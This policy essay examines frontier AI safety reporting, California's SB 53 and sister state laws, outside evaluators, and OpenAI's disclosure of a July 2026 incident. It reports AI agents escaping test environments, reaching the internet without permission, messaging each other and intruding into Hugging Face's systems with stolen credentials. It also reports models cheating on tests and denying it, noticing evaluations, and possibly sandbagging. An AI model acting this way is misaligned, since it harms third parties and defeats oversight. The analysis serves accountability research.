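This gives readers evidence both for and against Anthropic's conclusion. Because of the trouble with tools, the exercise may have understated what the model can do. The low feasibility scores and Anthropic's account of how the model fails support the conclusion. In its September card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic had similarly explained that the model hadn't improved on several weaknesses that kept an earlier model below CB-2.

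The baseline is less solid. No one was timed doing the work without the model, so the figure of fifteen working days is an estimate. Participants were also estimating when, in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 (81%) said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, and they may have misjudged what they could have done alone. Even if those 16 were a random sample of suitable scientists, the confidence interval around the 81% would run from about 57% to 93%.

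A trial can measure the difference directly by giving the model to some people and withholding it from others. Anthropic has run such trials. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise attempted tasks with and without the model.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably hasn't reached CB-2, but asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Reed and colleagues found the same gap in all three cards from 2025. Anthropic may have moved further from STREAM on this point. *Section 2*, another unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview card, explains that the safety policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on scores that rule a danger in or out, and more on an overall assessment of risk.

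There is a good argument for this change. As models reach expert level on one written test after another, the remaining question is whether they have the judgement to run a whole project, which can't be determined from a single score. But without a stated threshold, outsiders can't tell whether any result would have changed the developer's conclusion. As a compromise, Reed and colleagues suggest that the developer publish in advance an indicative set of results that would raise its assessment of the risk, while remaining free to change its mind and explain why.

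Reporting on elicitation has improved somewhat. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that the model had a two-hour limit on tool use and a limit of one million tokens for a task in designing RNA sequences. Human participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours. Readers need to know these limits to ask whether the model would have scored higher with a larger allowance. Anthropic's cards for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 also include a public log of corrections, so readers can see when a published result has changed. These examples don't show that STREAM caused the improvements.

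### Formats for other kinds of test

The Mythos 5.2 exercise falls partly outside STREAM's scope. Version 1 covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. It offers only preliminary guidance on trials that measure how much a model helps people, and doesn't fully cover red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous help. Both kinds of exercise are now central to decisions about new weapons, but the format for reporting their results is less developed than the one for benchmarks.

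McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending STREAM to cyberattacks or AI research would be fairly straightforward. That seems right for the questions about versions, safeguards and elicitation, but it is less obvious for statistics, because a test of AI research may consist of one long project. For example, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.1 on Sunlight, a task in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. With only one task, a developer can't calculate a confidence interval across questions, so a common format would have to include questions about repeated runs and how far graders agreed on each report.

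Several other formats cover parts of the problem. Audit Cards record the circumstances of a test, such as the testers' resources, their access to data and whether anyone reviewed the work. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers a benchmark's limitations and how to interpret its results. In its statement of principles, SecureBio explains that its rules for outside assessments expand on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. McCaslin and colleagues reviewed earlier proposals in 2025 and found none that both covered the whole evaluation process and was easy to use in a system card.

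STREAM describes the Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist as perhaps the most successful standard of this kind. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, introduced the checklist in 2019, and other conferences have widely adopted similar rules. Conferences have leverage over researchers, who need their papers accepted. STREAM lacks this leverage because developers can publish system cards without anyone's approval, although California's SB 53 now requires large developers to report some of their test results.

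### What outside testers add

Outside testers can examine evidence that never appears in a system card. To assess Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, METR interviewed an Anthropic employee and received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire. METR also had 10 business days to run a few tests of its own and could read the model's reasoning during that time.

The terms of that access affect how much weight the findings deserve. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, which removes one reason to please the developer. But Anthropic supplied much of the evidence, and could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The summary reflects METR's view on 23 September, almost seven weeks before release, and concerns an early snapshot of the model. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research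 and development, but was uncertain. METR directs readers to a later assessment for which it had much more internal information.

In that later assessment, Mowshowitz reports, METR estimated that AI was making Anthropic's research and development about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. Anthropic had said in its Opus 5.5 card that its internal measures didn't show a sustained doubling caused by AI. With a possible value as high as 3, METR's estimate doesn't establish that the true figure is below 2, for the same reason that 62 correct answers out of 100 don't establish that a model beats experts. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating research, and readers would have had much less evidence for judging that dispute without METR's estimate.

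An outside reviewer can also judge whether the evidence is good enough, a question STREAM leaves to the reader. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed non-public material and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. A developer could receive such a verdict even if it met STREAM's criterion for connecting its evidence to its conclusion.

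Outside review is less consistent for biological risk. SecureBio assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, but Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of its chemical and biological conclusions for Mythos 5.1. Those conclusions relied heavily on the judgement of a few experts, which a second group could usefully check.

### What good reporting cannot repair

A developer can report every detail of a bad test. If the questions are too easy or have little to do with building a weapon, a complete report will help readers notice the problem, but they still won't know what a better test would have found.

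Models can also get high scores by cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may get the same score as one that can carry out the attack. STREAM's sample answer on elicitation has testers read records of the model's work for "spurious failures", where the set-up prevented it from succeeding, but they also need to check for successes achieved by cheating.

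A harder problem arises when a model suspects that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation examines how a model chooses to behave, not what it is able to do. Considering the possibility doesn't mean that the model believed it or acted differently because of it. But good behaviour becomes weaker evidence, since a model that behaves well only under observation would produce the same results.

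Developers can report how often a model's written reasoning mentions a suspected test, and compare the model's behaviour with and without such mentions. If 96% of cases include one, only 4% remain for comparison, and these may differ from the rest in other ways. A model might also suspect a test without mentioning it.

If a model deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous abilities, the low score would wrongly reassure people. STREAM treats a poor result on an easy test as strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, but this is true only if the model was trying to do well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

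## California's SB 53: published safety frameworks and risk reports

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish their own rules for managing catastrophic risks, and to follow them. They must also report on the risks of each new model when they release it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. California can fine a large developer that doesn't publish the required report, but SB 53 lets each company choose its own tests, decide which results would be alarming, and say how it would respond.

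### Which companies and which risks

A company is a frontier developer under SB 53 if it has trained, or started to train, a general model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That many operations would take 100,000 chips just under 12 days if each chip performed 10^15 operations a second. The total includes fine-tuning and other later training. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Act, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), places most of its duties and all of its fines on large developers.

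Outsiders can't say for certain who has crossed the computing threshold, because few developers publish how much computing power they used. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates from May 2026 that put only three models above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS concluded that the threshold would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. But Anthropic, which has no model on that list, had already published a framework to comply with SB 53. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, taking into account how easily outsiders can verify which companies they cover.

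Computing power is also a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the largest ones. The EU's AI Office can place a smaller model directly in its strictest category. California's legislators considered a much weaker version, in which the attorney general would have had to ask them for a new law, but they dropped it.

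SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision;
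- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This definition would not cover a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people in separate conversations, however many of them it harmed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also covers threats to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation.

### What companies publish and what they file

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also describe its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased model weights, its response to incidents, its internal governance, and its approach to recognised standards. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a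 material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

California's legislators wrote in the Act that the public needs "standardized, and objective reporting", but the law standardises only the topics developers must cover. One developer could classify a model as dangerous if it helps a biology student, another only if it helps a professional weapons scientist, and both would comply. A regulator can check each company against its own framework but can't easily use the frameworks to rank the companies.

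When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report that includes the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. Because the law requires only summaries, a company can leave out the sample questions, expert baselines and elicitation details that STREAM calls for.

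Releasing a model means making it available to a third party. A developer can therefore use a model internally for months, including to write code or run experiments, without publishing a transparency report. To cover this period, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They send these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and tell the office about.

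Companies can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The full text could serve as evidence in a later investigation, but the Act doesn't give any official a specific right to demand it. No independent body has to confirm that the redactions are reasonable.

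### One release: GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026 led to what may be the first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53. OpenAI had already published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and it published a system card with the model. Any summary of the risks from using the model internally would have gone to the state in confidence, so the public can't know what it contained.

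| Document | Who can read it | What the state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Everyone, apart from redactions | Sue if the company breaks its own rules or publishes a framework that omits required topics |
| Transparency report, usually a system card | Everyone, apart from redactions | Sue if required summaries are missing, or if a statement about catastrophic risk is materially false or misleading |
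| Summary of risks from internal use | State staff with a specific need to know | Sue if the company doesn't send it |
| Whistleblower's report to the attorney general | The attorney general's office | Pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies |

Only the attorney general can bring these cases, and fines depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer. SB 53 gives the state no power to delay a release, order another test or make a company adopt a stricter framework.

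The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the company's first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). At that level, the framework required safeguards designed to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

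OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests, and that its internal experts agreed. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and disagreed that they were ambiguous.

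A court would have to decide what the framework meant and then whether the model had long-range autonomy. The second question might be harder, because OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for a company that breaks its framework.

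The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office will need technical staff to judge disputes like this one. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

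This allegation was possible only because OpenAI had published a fairly specific promise. A company that had promised only "appropriate safeguards" would have been much harder to accuse. SB 53 therefore gives developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks, just as the threat of copyright claims gives them a reason to describe their training data vaguely. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

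### Employees as a check

Employees can see whether a company follows its framework, while outsiders can judge this only from what the company publishes. SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing staff who have reasonable cause to believe there is a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who reported the problem, and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except anyone accused in the report.

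If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, the serious events that developers must report to the state. A software engineer who noticed a false statement in a system card might not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

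### Frameworks in 2026

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its framework, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But the institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, said the frameworks had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions.

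Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the company now has two documents. The compliance framework covers SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the older Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of what Anthropic considers best practice. The company is open about this division, but it can make its more ambitious promises in a document that SB 53 doesn't oblige it to follow.

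Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it would stop developers from quietly abandoning commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) offers some evidence on whether developers still do this. Zhu collected the public safety frameworks of twelve developers and traced commitments through twelve revisions. For eight of these revisions, the company had published some account of its changes, such as a changelog or a blog post. Zhu then asked whether someone reading only that account would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction.

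Companies did not clearly disclose 64% of the material changes in their accounts of the revisions. About half of these changes were missing entirely, and the rest appeared only in general terms, such as a remark that procedures had changed. Across all twelve revisions, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies left 70% of weakenings unclear or unmentioned, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

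Google DeepMind, for example, had a threshold for AI that speeds up research, which it illustrated with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace. When it announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, it replaced this with a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", which is much harder to test.

Zhu's exact percentages are uncertain because deciding whether an announcement is clear takes judgement, and Zhu was the only human coder, using AI models to help with the coding and to check it. When two other models coded a sample, the share of unclear or unmentioned changes was a few percentage points lower, but weakening was still the most common kind of change.

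The study doesn't show whether SB 53 has worked. Companies left 60% of changes unclear or unmentioned in the three revisions before the law took effect, and 67% in the five after. But the later five include revisions by Naver, a South Korean company, and to Anthropic's voluntary policy, which SB 53 doesn't require the companies to justify.

Zhu's best point is that a company can justify changing its framework without disclosing every change. In version 3.0 of its voluntary policy, Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened commitments that it had made regardless of what its competitors did, but it didn't mention 27 of the 86 material changes. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. A company could leave similar gaps when it justifies changes to a legally required framework. Zhu proposes that developers list each material change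 and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text.

Anthropic's compliance framework includes a list of changes across four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. But Anthropic has removed the three earlier versions from the site that hosted them, so readers can't check the list. xAI published no account of its June 2026 revision, in which Zhu counted 44 material changes. If xAI relies on that document to comply with SB 53, it may have had to publish a justification within 30 days. Zhu doesn't allege a breach, and the Act doesn't define a "material modification".

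### Trust but verify

The first argument for letting companies write their own rules is that governments know so little. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma" for legislators. If they act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait until the evidence is clear, serious harm may already have happened. For example, a 2024 law that set a pass mark on a written biology test would probably be of little use now, because models match experts on such tests.

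Under SB 53, the state instead trusts companies, which have most of the technical expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047, first set out this approach as "trust but verify".

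I find the argument for gathering evidence first convincing, but SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. The state can read what companies send it and sue over what it can prove is false, but the Act gives it no right to test a model or inspect a company's records. If a company reported in a summary that internal use posed little risk, officials would have few ways to check this unless an employee came forward.

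Singer and colleagues also regard the law as only a first step. They want California to strengthen the system of organisations that can test and assess models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI. Some early choices are still open, such as how much detail a framework needs and which incident reports officials should deal with first. Since working on the report, one member of the writing group has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' filings, and another has joined Anthropic.

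On 18 November 2026, eight days after Carnegie published its report, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement. Newsom now supports a shutdown power similar to the one in SB 1047, which he vetoed. CSIS had observed, in an analysis covering events up to June, that state legislators lost interest in such powers after that veto.

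California proposed stronger rules within a year of SB 53 taking effect, which could be a success for the evidence-first approach. But little of the public evidence that the law was meant to produce had arrived. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) notes that the state's yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports begin only in 2027. The governor's office instead cited dozens of incidents in which models had escaped from test environments and attacked outside platforms. Officials may have learned more from confidential filings, but the public can't tell whether they did.

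The recommendations are not yet law. Newsom has signed two related bills. SB 813 sets up a system for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Both bills should increase the supply of qualified checkers, but SB 53 doesn't require a developer to hire one.

### New York, Illinois and the problem of audits

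New York and Illinois have adopted much the same law, with the same two thresholds.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework and transparency report | Required | Required, with identical contents | Required, with closely similar contents |
| Whistleblower protection in the Act | Yes | No | Yes, with extra duties on internal reporting |
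| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 1 January 2028 |

A developer could probably use one safety framework in California, New York and Illinois. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template for all three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) even calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". Some lawyers still see a growing burden, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, warn of an "emerging patchwork" of state rules, though this objection has little force for the main public documents.

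The objection is stronger when applied to the laws' details. Their deadlines for reporting incidents differ, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Michigan and Massachusetts have also considered bills. Similar laws may therefore diverge as officials interpret and amend them.

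Other critics think the states ask too little. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, argued that disclosure would keep falling short without binding standards. They wanted the government to set the standards and independent auditors to examine advanced models. They also complained that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

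California legislators added a compulsory audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, and New York legislators dropped theirs after fierce opposition, according to CSIS. Both states instead ask developers to disclose how involved outside evaluators were, so a company that used none can comply by saying so. The EU's code of practice requires outside evaluation, but exempts a company if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

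With its audits, Illinois will be the first state to test the alternative. Levi and colleagues describe the audits as yearly checks of whether a developer complies with the Act, and much of the Act requires developers to follow their own frameworks. An auditor could therefore find full compliance with a weak framework, and one who reads only the latest version could miss a promise that the company had quietly removed. Audits would still catch some things that California can't, such as a safeguard that the company described but never installed.

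A supporter of SB 53 could reply that it is too early to require audits when experts still disagree about how to test for many of the risks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason not to write specific tests into law, but a weaker reason not to have an outsider check whether a company ran the tests it reported, since that doesn't require agreement on the best test.

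### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override all three laws through pre-emption, the doctrine that a valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it or that Congress has chosen to displace. Under its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it.

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that the order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order also created a task force to bring lawsuits and raised the possibility of withholding some federal funding from states with burdensome AI laws. It didn't cancel those laws, which a president generally can't do alone. Earlier in 2025, Congress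 had dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

During 2026, members of Congress considered several replacements:

- A bipartisan House draft in June would have made large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states from "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.
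- Senate negotiators worked on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September.
- Another Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure by certain AI companies, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.

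None of these had replaced SB 53 by mid-November 2026. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wanted Congress to set minimum standards and let states go further. Anthropic also wants a federal transparency law, so that requirements are consistent across the country.

CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. This testing depends on the companies' consent. California can compel companies to send documents but can't test the models they describe. A national law that combined a legal duty to disclose with access to the models would make verification much more realistic. A law that only copied California's public reporting rules and cancelled the states' other powers would leave regulators with less than they have now.

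### Disclosing how AI builds AI

SB 53 reveals little about how far developers rely on AI to build their next models. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic made the filing because it planned to sell shares. Such filings are meant to inform investors, and a private company wouldn't need to make one.

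The figure matters for safety because a company that automates its research may improve its models faster than its staff can check them, but it is a poor measure of that danger. A model can write nearly all of a company's code while people still choose the experiments and judge the results. Companies may also count differently, for instance in whether they include code that an engineer heavily edited. METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research and development is closer to what a regulator needs, but much less certain.

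The confidential summaries under SB 53 may not fill this gap. A developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, but the Act doesn't require it to disclose how much of its research AI performs. A developer could report that the risk is low without giving any figure for automation.

In late October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the disclosures would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in that work. The proposal would also address a weakness that Singer and colleagues found in SB 53. Newsom's advisers want similar transparency in California and the power to cap automation. A cap would be hard to enforce without an agreed way to measure automation.

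*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts information about internal deployments into four categories: what a model can do, how the company uses it, what safeguards the company applies, and who governs its use. The scheme is meant for both public system cards and the private reports that SB 53 requires. A developer could, for example, publish the share of research tasks that AI agents complete without human help, and tell only the state which weaknesses it had found in its monitoring of those agents. Competitors would learn something about the company's pace from the public figure, but not its methods. The Office of Emergency Services could compare companies only if they all defined a "research task" in the same way, which SB 53 doesn't require.

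## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: who was told, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, a day after it realised that its models were responsible, and European officials say it told them before it told the public. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed an incident report with California. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since May, but the company did not give a full account of them until 26 August.

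### What each announcement revealed

Hugging Face, the victim, made the first announcement in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. It told users that an autonomous system of AI agents had reached some of its internal datasets and credentials. The company didn't know which model powered the agents. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for software, and to review recent activity on their accounts.

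OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its research systems, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials and had found an OpenAI address in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the following day.

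| Date | Regulators | Other developers | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July: Hugging Face's disclosure | Law enforcement had a report of an unknown attacker | Could prepare for a similar attack, but had no reason to check their own tests | Hugging Face's users knew to replace their tokens |
| 21 July: OpenAI's statement | Knew which company to question | Could check whether their own models had escaped from tests | OpenAI's customers learned that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model on sale to them, had taken part |
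| 28 July: OpenAI's update | Could see that the agents had also used accounts at four other services | Learned which third-party software had failed | Learned that other services were involved, but not which ones |
| 26 August: OpenAI's full report | Could ask why tests continued after alerts in June and July | Could look for the same warning signs in their own records | Learned how far the agents got, and that OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data |

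OpenAI's first statement made its monitoring look better than the full report supports. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". But the alert on 19 July concerned separate activity on OpenAI's own systems, and it came six days after the agents' last known access to Hugging Face. OpenAI linked its models to the attack on Hugging Face only when the two companies compared information.

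Details emerged slowly. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more information, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before. A few days later, Hugging Face published a 23-page report to which OpenAI had contributed, but OpenAI added only seven bullet points to its own statement, according to Fortune (2026). On 29 July OpenAI announced that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings and the terms of their work.

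### Warning signs inside OpenAI

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dates the first warning to late May, when an internal team noticed agents passing messages to one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test could continue.

On 5 July, after another alert, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI shut the service down and told its developer, JFrog, about the flaw the next day. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

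OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. Needing hindsight is a fair excuse for the messages in May, which could have looked like a curiosity, but a much weaker one for July, when OpenAI restarted the tests two days after staff confirmed that agents had taken over part of its own network.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages were. These leaders would have had to decide whether to warn anyone, but they lacked information that others in the company already had. A law that requires prompt reports to a regulator does little good if the information hasn't reached the leaders who need it.

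OpenAI warned JFrog quickly, as is normal in software security. Such a report helps the vendor fix its product, but other AI developers don't learn from it that agents in their own tests might behave the same way. OpenAI's later review also found that agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, in work unrelated to the July intrusion. If staff had noticed this at the time, they would have known to contact Hugging Face.

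### What the authorities heard

A rapporteur in the European Parliament, a member who leads its work on a particular file, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. But Commission officials told Foo (2026), a Reuters reporter, on 31 July that OpenAI had informed them privately before going public, as had Anthropic, which had just disclosed incidents of its own. Both accounts could be true if the Commission didn't tell Parliament.

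OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July and went public on 21 July, so it could hardly have given the Commission much more than a day's advance notice. It also reported the incident to the AI Office under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which gives no date for the formal report.

The AI Office needed more information than early notice had given it. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the office found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient. By mid-October it had sent both companies formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. By then the Commission could fine companies, a power it lacked in July.

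It is harder to tell whether OpenAI reported the incident to California. OpenAI's July statement mentions no regulator. SB 53 directs incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services and exempts them from public records requests, so the lack of a public report doesn't show that OpenAI failed to file one.

California's first publicly recorded response came in September, when Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that a subpoena followed around the start of October. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted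 messages.

OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. Both sides could be right, because a company can publish a good account of one incident and still withhold the list of all the others, which Bonta says he asked for.

### Whether the law required a report

Most American disclosure rules apply only after harm has happened. In a September Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad duty to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour if it hasn't caused concrete harm. A company that sees alarming behaviour in its own tests may not have to tell the public unless the behaviour leads to a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or triggers an industry-specific rule.

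| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | The July incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rules | A cybersecurity incident that a public company judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgement | Applies only to public companies |
| State data-breach laws | Exposure of certain personal information | Varies by state | Any duty would probably fall on Hugging Face, which held the data |
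| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Arguable |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | Lawyers disagree, but OpenAI reported it |

Older rules such as data-breach laws fit this incident poorly. Those laws protect the people whose information leaks, so they place duties on the company that was breached. The company whose agents broke in may have no duty to report, even though only it knows what it was testing and whether the same model has done this elsewhere.

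SB 53 is the main exception in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no American legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, which is too sweeping. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report four kinds of event:

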